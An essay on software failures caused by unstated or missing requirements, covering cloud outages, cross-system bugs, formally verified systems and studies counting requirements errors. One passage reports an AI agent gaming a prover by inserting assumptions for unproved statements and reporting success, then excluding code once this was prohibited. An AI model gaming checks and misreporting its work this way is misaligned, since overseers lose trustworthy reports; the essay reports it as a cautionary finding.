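The Cloudflare program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, infers that the server expected "pending_delete=true" and that the programmers had misunderstood how to pass the setting. The assumption, like the one behind the CrowdStrike outage, had never been true. It caused harm within ten minutes of the program's release, whereas wildcards had hidden CrowdStrike's mismatch for five months. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but not a program removing prefixes without a customer's request. The company now intends to define the format of requests to the server more strictly and to halt any process that withdraws prefixes unusually fast.

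Microsoft described the third case in the Azure status history. ExpressRoute gateways connect customers' own networks to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. To avoid interruptions, Microsoft updates one copy of a gateway, waits until the system marks it healthy, and then updates another. On 30 September 2026 the system marked restarted copies as healthy before they had recovered their settings and routes. The service that supplied the settings was overloaded, so the first copy was still waiting for them when the second restarted, and some customers lost their connection. After about 30 minutes the gateways fell back on settings they had stored locally.

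In the update procedure, "healthy" was supposed to mean "ready to carry traffic", much as in AWS's health checks the year before, but the check did not wait for the settings and routes to arrive. This presumably did little harm when settings arrived quickly. Microsoft plans to make the check wait for both, but does not expect to finish until March 2027. A different health check had worsened an outage of Microsoft's AI services in Sweden the day before. That check required a database connection, so when the network connections ran out, the system kept restarting programs that would have been more useful if left running.

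### How often systems fail together when each works as designed

Well-known outages can't show how common these failures are. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) looked for what they call cross-system interaction failures, which arise when independently maintained systems interact, although none has a bug by its own specification. They excluded cases in which one system went down and another could not tolerate the outage.

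The researchers first examined 55 public incident reports, including 20 recent ones each from Google and Microsoft and all 15 that AWS had published. Eleven of the incidents (20%) met the definition. They lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services. In one, a monitor that Google had taken out of use reported zero usage by the system that manages user identities. A second system, which allocates capacity, treated the zero as the expected load and reduced the identity system's capacity, which interrupted Gmail and YouTube.

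The 20% applies only to incidents serious enough for the companies to publish a report. Few of the reports gave much detail about causes, so the researchers had to use judgement to classify the incidents.

For more detail they turned to seven open-source systems that companies often run together. Spark and Flink process data, Hive and HBase organise it, HDFS stores files, Kafka carries streams of messages, and YARN allocates computing resources. The researchers searched the systems' bug databases for serious, resolved problems that mentioned at least two of them, and found 1,428. They drew a random sample of 360, and two people classified each one independently. A third of the sample, 120 cases, met the definition. They fell into three categories:

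| What the systems exchanged | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as tables, files and streams | 61 (51%) | Spark's code assumed that message numbers in Kafka always rise by one |
| Configuration and monitoring information | 39 (32%) | Spark wrongly overwrote Hive's settings while merging them with others |
| Control, such as requests for computing resources | 20 (17%) | Flink's code assumed that YARN would grant requests within half a second |

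Tang and colleagues also sorted the 61 data failures by the kind of mismatch between systems. They attributed 18 to wrong assumptions about how an interface behaved, nine to unstated conventions, and seven to values that had no defined meaning. These 34 failures most resemble the cloud outages, which also came from unstated assumptions. In the other 27, one system did not support an operation that another needed, or the two systems used different types for the same data.

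One of the undefined values was the size of a compressed file, which HDFS reported as −1. Spark checked that a file's size was zero or more before reading it, and the job failed if it was not. Each choice makes sense by itself, since a programmer can use an impossible number to mark a special case, and a careful programmer will reject one as a sign of an error. Someone writing Spark would have had little reason to ask whether a file could have a negative size.

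Spark's developers fixed the problem by changing the lowest acceptable size from 0 to −1. Spark could then read compressed files, but other programs that read from HDFS might still fail in the same way.

Of the 115 failures for which developers changed the code, 46 (40%) led only to better checks or error handling. For the other 69, developers changed how the two systems interacted. All but one of the repairs were in the system that made the request. Changing the system that answers is harder because other programs may already depend on its current behaviour.

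Some repairs took several attempts. Flink requested computing resources from YARN every half second, each time repeating the requests that YARN had not yet granted. When a job needed a lot of resources, YARN could not keep up, and Flink sent it more than 4,000 requests. Flink's developers made the interval adjustable in May 2019, but they didn't rewrite the code to stop depending on a quick response until November.

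The bug databases probably overrepresent failures that people notice. In 89 of the 120 cases something crashed or failed to run, and users are less likely to report a system that silently produces wrong results. The seven systems also handle large amounts of data in complicated formats, so the proportions may differ in other systems.

### Testing two systems together

Each system had many tests, but few of them checked how it worked with another system. Tang and colleagues found that only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check whether parts work together, involved another system that Spark depended on. Even those used one particular version of the other system, which might not be the version a company had installed.

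They then built a test for Spark and Hive, the pair with the most failures in their sample. It wrote data through one of three interfaces, two in Spark and one in Hive, and read it back through the same interface or another. They repeated this with three file formats. The 422 test values covered every data type in the published documentation, and about half were deliberately invalid.

The test did not take its expected results from the specification of either program. It applied three general rules:

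- Valid data should come back as it went in.
- The systems should reject invalid data, or correct it and tell the user.
- The result should not depend on the interface or the file format.

A tester can apply these rules without knowing which assumption is missing, which makes them useful where tests written from a specification would pass.

The test exposed 15 discrepancies. In one, Spark stored small whole numbers in a file format that converted them to a larger type, and then could not read them back. In another, one of Spark's interfaces returned an error for a decimal number with too many digits, while the other turned it into an empty value. The researchers reported 13 of the 15 to the developers, who acknowledged nine but called only two of them bugs. For others, they said users could avoid these problems by changing a setting. That can be hard, because Spark's query language alone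 has more than 350 settings.

A test like this might have caught the CrowdStrike fault if someone had thought to use a specific value in the 21st field, and the Cloudflare fault if someone had thought to run the feature query under the new permissions. It would probably have missed the AWS fault, which occurred only when one enactor fell unusually far behind at a particular moment.

### Whether these are ordinary coding errors

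One could object that better programming would have prevented these failures without any change to a specification. The CrowdStrike outage is the strongest example. A bounds check, which confirms that a position in a list exists before the program reads it, would have stopped the computers from crashing. Programmers learn to write such checks early, and can do so without knowing anything about templates or attack patterns. CrowdStrike listed the missing check as a separate finding and added it within a week.

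A bounds check would have prevented the crash, but Falcon would still have had no 21st value to compare with the pattern. It would presumably have missed the attack that the pattern described, and this failure might have gone unnoticed for much longer. CrowdStrike both added the check and corrected the number of values.

During its November outage, Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic-handling software, which responded differently to this kind of error. The newer version stopped and returned error pages. The older version did less harm. It kept working but wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

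The programming mistake at AWS was also familiar. The enactor checked a condition and acted on it after the condition might have changed, and Demirbas thinks anyone who knows concurrent systems could foresee the result. The engineers knew the usual remedy, which is to make the check part of the action. According to Kazuya's transcript, they did this for the locks. Each update first confirmed that the enactor still held the lock, and the whole update failed if it did not. They did not do the same for the plan's age, so probably nobody had identified it as something that needed protection at that point.

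The reply is stronger as a criticism of how people classify these failures. Tang and colleagues describe Mars Climate Orbiter as a classic cross-system failure, but their definition requires each system to be correct by its own specification, and NASA found that the orbiter's ground software had violated a written specification. CrowdStrike's outage does not meet the definition either. It is hard to know how many of the 120 open-source cases do, because many of the interfaces had no precise specification to violate. Better programming would not prevent all of these failures, since even programs mathematically proven correct have failed where they meet unverified code.

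The public accounts of the AWS outage and Cloudflare's November outage don't include the internal documents that would show whether anyone wrote down the missing rule. Cloudflare's January outage is easier to judge because anyone can read the 1987 standard. A programmer could have followed its wording and still put the records in the order that broke other people's software.

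## Bugs in programs that were mathematically proved correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers write the specification in a formal language, list their assumptions about the network, the operating system and whatever else the program depends on, and construct a proof. A program called a proof checker confirms each step. Unlike a test, which shows what happens for one input, a proof can cover every input.

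Careless programming could explain several of the cloud outages, so they are weak evidence that serious failures come from what specifications leave out. Verified programs are a better test, because a proof removes most programming errors from the code it covers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, explain that a programming error can survive in that code only if a matching fault in the specification or the proof tools hides it. When a verified program fails, the cause is probably something the proof did not cover.

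For a long time, few programs had proofs of correctness, because the proofs took so much work. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort of verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, at about 20 person-years, ten times the effort of building it.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. IronFleet uses MultiPaxos and Verdi uses Raft, two well-known protocols that make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar stores data with a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which anyone who can see the effect of a change can also see the change itself.

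The researchers read the code and documentation, looked for assumptions that might be false, and tested them. One of their tools altered the environment in ways that real operating systems and networks allow, for example by duplicating messages or interrupting a write to disk. When they found a bug in one system they looked for it in the other two, and they also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16:

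| System | In the specification | In the proof tools | In the connecting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The connecting code is the unverified layer that passes messages and files between the proved program and the operating system. Five of its 11 bugs involved communication, three involved files on disk, and three involved limits on memory or message size. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no bugs of this kind.

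The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and elsewhere, and found none in the protocols. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra, four widely used systems that are unverified. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since these four are large products with many users and the three verified systems are prototypes. The sample also shows that these proofs would cover little of a working product, since only 2% of the bugs were in protocols, while 70% were in data storage and management tools, which the prototypes mostly lacked.

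One Verdi bug did occur in code generated from a verified function. The function listed the log entries that a lagging server had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the available memory and crashed the leading server. The proof covered which entries belonged in the list, but not how much memory the function used.

### How two of the bugs escaped the proofs

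Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, a method of sending messages that can lose or duplicate them. The researchers built a test in which one duplicate broke causal consistency:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers A's first update again. The receiving server checks only that it already has every update on which this one depends. It does, so it applies the old update and "NA" overwrites "Request".
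4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key but finds "NA" under the first. C can see the reply but not the request that prompted it.

The proof assumed a network that never duplicates messages. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as the communication properties stated in their model hold, so the assumption was written down. It was part of D in Jackson and Zave's formula, but it was false for UDP, which the connecting code used. Anyone who compared the stated assumptions with UDP's behaviour could have found the bug.

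Users of a system like IronFleet generally expect each request to take effect once, but IronFleet's specification did not require this. A client that gets no reply will send its request again, so a server may receive the same request twice. IronFleet's code filtered out these duplicates, but when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation on IronFleet's counter to leave it at any value.

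The developers said they had known about the omission. Their definition of the guarantee did not require each request to be handled only once, and they thought the application could filter duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. No user would have noticed a problem, because the code filtered duplicates even though the specification did not require it, but a later programmer could have removed the filter without any warning from the proof tools.

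The IronFleet omission and Verdi's memory limit are good examples of requirements that nobody included in the specification. Many of the other bugs are ordinary programming errors in code that no proof covered. For instance, Verdi erased its old saved data before it had finished writing the new copy, so a crash in between lost both. It also used line breaks to separate commands but did not escape line breaks in clients' data, so a client could insert extra commands.

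The bugs were also partly bound to lie outside the proofs, because a proof that removes the errors in one part of a system leaves only the errors elsewhere. The 16 bugs therefore can't show what share of failures in ordinary software comes from missing requirements. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that unverified systems probably have bugs in their connecting code too. The notes also mention FSCQ, a verified file system whose specification for one disk operation did not match what some users expected.

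### Faults in the proof tools

Two of IronFleet's three tool bugs acted together. The package contained a 64-bit version of the prover, the program that searches for proofs, but 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on starting. The tool that managed the process read a first message reporting no errors and stopped before the second, which reported the crash. It then treated the program as verified, and would have done so even if the program had contradicted its specification.

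The serious tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all in helper programs around the core that reasons about proofs. More recently, people have found faults in a core too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in the kernel, the small program that checks every proof in the proof language Lean, according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes Lean's developers. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows another false proof that Lean marked as checked.

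These faults matter to anyone relying on a proof, but they differ from missing requirements because the checker can accept a program that violates even a complete specification.

### Verified cryptography in everyday use

HACL\*, a library of verified encryption code, has been used far more than the three prototypes, since both Firefox and Linux include parts of it. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes its record over nine years. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified connecting code, such as the part that handles the order of bytes on different processors. The connecting code has 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

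Bhargavan helped develop HACL\* and has an interest in defending the method, but the account concedes errors in the specifications. It also states that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts of libcrux, a newer library. Kobeissi disagrees in *Verification Theatre* (2026), whose latest version came out four months later, and lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, among them a wrong constant and a false proof.

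Kobeissi complains more broadly that developers do not tell users clearly what the proof covers. Anthropic was more careful about this with FlashProve, a program for proving which language model produced a given reply. FlashProve exists as a paper, a proved protocol and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that all three agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

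### Code and proofs written by AI agents

AI agents have reduced the human work that verification requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised agents that wrote and verified a collection of security programs, and the prover established 49,280 statements about them. One part, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work, although this is a single comparison.

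FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. The agent's routine for encoding a message always put two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The prover accepted the routine, which also passed the published tests for that size. These tests compare a program's output with known correct answers. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But according to the paper's summary of results, the prover had shown only that the FrodoKEM code had no run-time errors, such as reading outside a block of memory, and not that it computed the right result.

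A second bug was in the agent's version of SSH, a protocol for secure connections to other computers. Both sides calculate encryption keys from a list of values, and the agent put two of them in the wrong order. The prover accepted this too. The initial exchange with a standard SSH program appeared to work because it did not depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message was incorrect.

In both cases, a published standard specified the correct behavior before the agent began, but the requirement was missing from what the prover checked. Mars Polar Lander's altitude rule was similarly written down elsewhere but missing from the software requirements. Because the requirements already existed in writing, these bugs are weak evidence that software breaks where requirements were never written down.

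Philipp's agent also created gaps. When it could not prove some statements about another encryption scheme, it inserted a command that made the prover assume them, then reported success. After Philipp noticed and prohibited this, the agent excluded many pieces of code from the proof instead. A blanket ban on exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

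Verified code can still be very good. A group of AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a new version of the compression library zlib. Lean (2026) advertises it with a theorem that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem is not enough by itself, because two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. But the project had other theorems, and the code passed zlib's tests.

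kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with 105 million automated test runs. They revealed no memory errors in the verified code. They did reveal a crash in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written any theorems, and a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. A 156-byte file could trigger either one by claiming to contain an impossibly large amount of data.

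### A restaurant's payment system

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examined the payment software of Dubray's own restaurant. Claude models wrote the software, which must keep the records of the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company consistent. Claude agents also built a model of the software, and a program explored every state that model could reach, as Younas had done for the AWS outage. This gives less assurance than a proof of the code, because the model may differ from the code.

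The model satisfied every rule tested as long as it included only failures the software was designed to handle, such as a lost reply. The audit as a whole found seven gaps, all in failure handling. In most of them, the software gave up on a payment that might still go through and left no record for its recovery routine to find.

The most serious gap can cause a failure even when all the equipment works. If an employee cancels a sale while the register's request to set up the charge is still pending with the payment company, there is no charge to cancel yet. The payment company then sets up the charge, and the customer can still pay by tapping a card on the terminal. If that happens, the register shows a cancelled sale and nothing triggers a check for the payment. Dubray reproduced this by running the real software with a simulated payment company.

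The simulation had a fault of its own, which Dubray found with a single experiment on the payment company's test server. When the register repeats a request, the company returns an error that identifies the existing payment. The software looked for the payment's number in a field that the real reply did not contain, so the recovery steps for repeated requests could never run with the real service. Dubray and the Claude models had built the simulation with the same misunderstanding, so checking the software against it could not have revealed the problem.

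### Choosing what to prove

One can read this evidence as a strong argument for writing more specifications. Code has mostly satisfied the properties that engineers stated and proved, even under a determined search for bugs. Writing a specification also exposes assumptions. Chapar's assumption about the network was written down where anyone could check it, unlike Cloudflare's assumption about its database query. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that a formal specification makes engineers state, earlier than anything else in a project would, which parts of a system trust each other.

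Proofs can also expose conflicts between parts of a program. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system kernel, with 1.6 million lines of proof. The agents wrote a specification for each function and ultimately proved one much simpler theorem about the whole kernel. If two parts have conflicting specifications, the proof of that theorem fails. This method would catch many mismatches like those behind the cloud outages, but only where the proof covers both programs.

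Lim and colleagues argue that the difficulty has moved from constructing proofs to choosing what to prove. The project behind Anthropic's 123 libraries took its specifications from fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers had already written to feed random data to a library. Each theorem states that one harness does not crash on any input below 64 megabytes.

To show the weakness, Lim and colleagues wrote a small library that reads data in pieces. The proof succeeds because its harness opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it, which never causes a crash. But the library compares the size of each request with the total amount of data instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The theorem covers only a single read, even though the library is meant for reading in pieces.

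This example is invented, but the problem is common. In 29 of the real libraries, the harnesses used an average of 22.1% of the available functions. Lim and colleagues had AI agents write broader harnesses that allow any legitimate sequence of calls, and these used 89.3%. The broader harnesses are also harder to prove, and the researchers have published them as a challenge for others.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. It found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule the code was supposed to obey, but only eight when it had to infer the rule. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of stating the rule, because a rule chosen to match a known bug also hints at where to look. Models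 are also getting better at inferring such rules. In ordinary code review, without being given the rules, Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15.

A proof can also make a bad decision look sound. Sistany warns that if engineers misjudge which parts of a system to trust, their mistake will be "faithfully proved correct". Teams facing a deadline may weaken a specification until the proof succeeds, and this can look like ordinary engineering judgement. Sistany recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code.

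Some requirements cannot be inferred from the code, whether by a person or a model. An early fix for Dubray's payment software automatically refunded customers in certain cases. Dubray, as the restaurant's owner, then pointed out that the register could not control which employees issued refunds, so the fix would in effect have let all of them do so. In the final version, a person issues refunds through the payment company's website, which has its own login. Dubray acknowledges that the formal methods could not have found this requirement.

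## How often missing requirements cause failures

In 1986 Nancy Leveson wrote that most accidents involving software are due to errors in the requirements specification. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University went further in 1998 and blamed requirements errors for over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems. Ladkin's main source was a study from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Ladkin himself said "has become folklore". Johnson and Holloway (2006), in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*, quote both claims and urge more caution.

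Researchers who have counted cases attribute between about 8% and 44% of failures to missing requirements. Some counted bugs that engineers caught before release, and others counted accidents. They also defined "requirements" differently.

### Errors found while testing Voyager and Galileo

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 software errors found during late testing of two JPL planetary missions, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 209 were safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely.

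About half of the safety-related errors were functions that existed but behaved wrongly. In others, the program omitted a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable, or interacted wrongly with another component. Of the errors that involved wrong values in conditions and limits, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all the errors.

Safety-related faults at interfaces came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, as on Mars Polar Lander. Leveson had claimed in *Building Safe Software* (1986) that most accidents originate at the interfaces between subsystems. For the other kinds of fault, the main cause was that people had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors with that cause, the requirement was missing. Those errors are only part of the 209 safety-related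 ones, so missing requirements must account for a smaller share of all 387 errors.

The errors that were not safety-related more often came from weaknesses in design. This difference is more informative than the totals because Lutz took both groups from the same projects and applied the same categories to them. It supports the view that dangerous errors tend to start earlier, in the requirements. But engineers found all of these errors before launch, so none is an example of a missing requirement causing a loss.

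### Requirements discovered in testing and in flight

Staff at JPL file an anomaly report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, even if the software was correct. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, used these reports to separate requirements nobody had recognised from existing requirements somebody had misunderstood, whereas most other counts combine the two.

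They studied 463 reports from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, and the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. In an earlier paper, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003), they explain that each of them classified every report separately, and that they then settled their differences. The later paper gives these numbers:

| What the report revealed | Testing | In flight |
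|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement, added to the software | 46 | 11 |
| A missing requirement, added to an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstood requirement, explained better in the documents | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstood requirement, with nothing changed | 26 | 4 |

Missing requirements therefore account for 11% of the test reports and 10% of the critical reports from flight. The share is larger among reports that led to a change in the spacecraft's own software, at 21% in testing (46 of 218) and 25% in flight (11 of 44). Someone could justifiably quote the result as either "a tenth" or "a quarter", depending on which reports they count.

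Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (2003) describes the 11 cases from flight. Seven involved rare events. In three, an unusual situation caused an overflow, and in another, a cloud of debris temporarily prevented a spacecraft from determining its position. The remaining four involved hardware. In two of those, engineers discovered an unexpected physical effect, such as noise in sensors near an antenna. In the other two, a part had failed and the new software made up for it. These last two cases are weak evidence that the original requirements were at fault.

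That problem comes from the method, which classifies an anomaly by what engineers changed afterwards. Engineers can often change software on a distant spacecraft when they cannot repair the hardware. The method is also likely to miss the worst failures, because nobody can send new software to a lost spacecraft.

Of the other changes to flight software, 15 affected only the code and nine only the design, so ordinary corrections outnumbered new requirements by about two to one. None of the 11 new requirements replaced one that had been wrong. Lutz and Mikulski had hoped to learn how to prevent such anomalies, but found it hard to see how better requirements work before launch would have prevented them.

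### Fifty-five incidents in aerospace and elsewhere

Accident data bear more directly on Leveson's claim. Prokop (2023), in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Nine-tenths were in aerospace, and the rest included incidents with radiotherapy machines and large internet outages. Two NASA teams had collected every well-documented incident they could find in which software behaved unexpectedly and might, in hindsight, have been written differently.

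Prokop judged that adding code could have averted 22 of the 55 incidents (40%), but that nine of these 22 (16% of all the incidents) could not reasonably have been foreseen. Ten of the 55 (18%) were traditional programming errors, although the paper's abstract gives 16%. Only one incident, an outage at Amazon Web Services in 2020, counts as both missing code and a programming error.

The other 24 incidents were neither. Half of them came from wrong data or commands, including the mismatched units on Mars Climate Orbiter. So the small number of programming errors does not mean that most of the other failures came from missing requirements.

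Missing code is also not quite the same as a missing requirement. Prokop gives the example of the F-22 fighter, whose computer systems crashed as it crossed the international date line on its first overseas deployment in 2007. Someone could have written a requirement that calculations must work across the date line, but Prokop doubts that requirements are ever detailed enough in practice to cover such cases. He suggests that a realistic test might have been a better way to find the fault.

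The 16% is even less certain, and Prokop calls the category highly subjective. It includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after the software responded to a faulty sensor. The exact sequence may have been hard to predict, but engineers routinely plan for faulty sensors, so another analyst could easily exclude those crashes.

### The Health and Safety Executive's 34 incidents

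The figure most often quoted to support the general claim comes from a review of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published in 1995. The second edition, *Out of control* (2003), kept the original analysis.

A trade news report from 2004, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives the primary causes:

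| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Johnson and Holloway cite the same review but give different figures, attributing 40% of incidents to requirements, 26% to hardware failures, 17% to "system use", 11% to software bugs and 6% to maintenance. Most of these categories do not match HSE's. The 44% figure is also more plausible than 40% because it corresponds to 15 of the 34 incidents, whereas no whole number of incidents out of 34 gives 40%.

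The correct figure has also been used to support an exaggerated claim. The tutorial slides *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* quote it accurately under the statement "Most accidents are caused by poor requirements". Inadequate specification was the largest category, but it covered fewer than half of the incidents.

HSE also chose case studies with obvious defects that people could have prevented, because it wanted to raise awareness rather than measure how common each cause is. An inadequate specification may contain a wrong requirement instead of omitting a necessary one, so the share due to missing requirements was probably below 44%.

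### How categories change the result

Johnson and Holloway compare two analyses of bug reports whose results differ by a factor of three. Otto Vinter classified 24% of more than 1,000 reports from seven embedded software projects as requirements problems. In an earlier analysis of more than 16,000 reports from large US government-funded projects, Boris Beizer classified only 8% that way.

Johnson and Holloway think it unlikely that government projects were so much better at requirements. They suggest that the difference comes from how the reports were categorized. Vinter sorted reports into nine broad groups, and Beizer used several dozen narrower ones. An analyst with only a few groups to choose from may put a report under requirements when a more specific heading would fit better. This is plausible, but Johnson and Holloway do not report testing it directly by sorting the same reports both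 ways. Differences between the projects may also explain part of the gap.

Vinter subdivided the 24% of reports that fell under requirements. Of these, 48% involved a misunderstanding, typically a disagreement about how to interpret an existing requirement. Another 27% involved a changed requirement, and 19% involved a missing constraint. Missing constraints therefore accounted for about 5% of all reports. The 24% figure is a poor estimate of how often nobody had written the requirement down, but 5% is probably too low because some of the misunderstandings may have come from vague or incomplete wording.

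### Hindsight and the engine that lost its fuel

Better categories would not remove Johnson and Holloway's main objection, which concerns hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was foreseeable once it is known. They describe the faulty reasoning that engineers would have fixed a problem they knew about, so an unfixed problem means they failed to capture a requirement. This reasoning fits any accident equally well, so it can't show that a missed requirement caused a particular one.

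Their example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in its right engine soon after taking off from Launceston, Australia, on 4 October 2002. An electronic controller regulated the engine's fuel. It had two channels, so that one could take over if the other failed, but on this flight both failed:

- Channel A regularly checked its memory for corruption. The programmers had filled the unused part of the memory with binary ones, and some of these turned into zeros. The check failed, and the channel shut down.
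- Channel B had cracks in the solder joints of five resistors. The resistors and the circuit board expanded by different amounts as they warmed up, and this strained the joints.

With both channels down, the controller cut power to the fuel valve. A spring closed the valve and the engine stopped. The crew landed safely on the other engine.

This could count as a requirements failure, because nobody had required the software to tolerate the most likely kind of memory corruption on this hardware. The manufacturer later filled the unused memory with zeros instead, but deciding what to put there could also belong to detailed design. And if an earlier document had required the controller to withstand flipped bits, the software would have violated that requirement, and the failure would lie in the design or the testing.

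All of these descriptions leave out Channel B, which also had to fail. Both channels used the same type of resistor, so the backup offered little protection against cracked joints. Intermittent faults did not always produce a warning for the maintenance staff. Twenty days later, the same aircraft lost power in its left engine, although the aviation authority had ordered daily reviews of its fault codes. That engine's controller also had cracked joints. Johnson and Holloway worry that an investigator who settled on the memory requirement might have missed the circuit boards.

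The manufacturer changed the memory, reinforced the resistors and improved the warnings. None of the recommendations dealt with how engineers should gather requirements. Johnson and Holloway suggest that investigators may be overlooking the subject, or may have accepted that perfect requirements are impossible and concentrated on making existing aircraft safe.

The example shows how blaming a failure on requirements can hide its other causes. It can't show how often that happens, because Johnson and Holloway studied only one incident in detail and chose one with a large hardware component. They believe it is typical of many accidents and mention Ariane 5 as another, but they don't count how many such accidents there are. They also accept that requirements problems are an important cause of failures.

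### One rocket under several headings

The loss of Ariane 5 is useful for testing the categories because the facts are hardly in dispute. A number too large for its 16-bit format shut down both guidance units. Ladkin calls the loss a requirements error because the new rocket's requirements left out a limit that had held for Ariane 4. Prokop's table lists it as a programming error with no missing code.

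Prokop's label is hard to reconcile with Prokop's own question, "could adding some code have averted the problem?" The answer is yes, because the engineers had protected other conversions against overflow, and similar code around the one that failed would have prevented the shutdown. Prokop may have regarded the unprotected conversion as a fault in existing code, but several incidents on the list of missing code could then be described the same way.

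Easterbrook (2005) asks a series of "why" questions about the loss, and the answers would support still other labels. Leaving out the error handler was a design decision, leaving the Ariane 4 software unchanged was a management decision, and the shutdown rule rested on a false assumption about the world. An analyst who must enter a single cause in a table has to omit the others. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, warn that attributing an accident to a single cause "is usually a serious mistake".

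Moving Ariane 5 to the list of missing code would raise Prokop's figure only from 40% to 42%. The larger concern is that other incidents may be equally debatable, and analysts who already believe in one explanation may classify them all to fit it. Having two people classify each case, as Lutz and Mikulski did, reduces careless mistakes but not a bias that both people share.

### Errors that the software had already detected

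Some serious failures happen even though software correctly signals an error, because other code then handles the error badly. In Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, for example, code failed to handle an error about an oversized file. Yuan and colleagues (2014) studied earlier failures of this kind.

A programmer can see from the code that a particular error is possible, and can test what happens next without knowing what might cause it. Finding such faults takes no special knowledge of rockets or databases, so these failures are evidence against the idea that engineers mainly need to imagine more situations.

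These failures do not fit neatly into one category, though. Under Prokop's question, a failure would probably count as missing code if the programmer never wrote any code to handle an error, but the same failure looks like a programming mistake if the code exists and is wrong. At Cloudflare, an unstated assumption about the database query also contributed.

Counts of routine corrections also suggest that coding mistakes remain important. In slides on software faults and their fixes, NASA (2016) reports that the main sources of change requests in the projects studied were coding faults, requirement faults and data problems, which together accounted for 82% to 86% of requests in each release.

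### Which version of the claim survives

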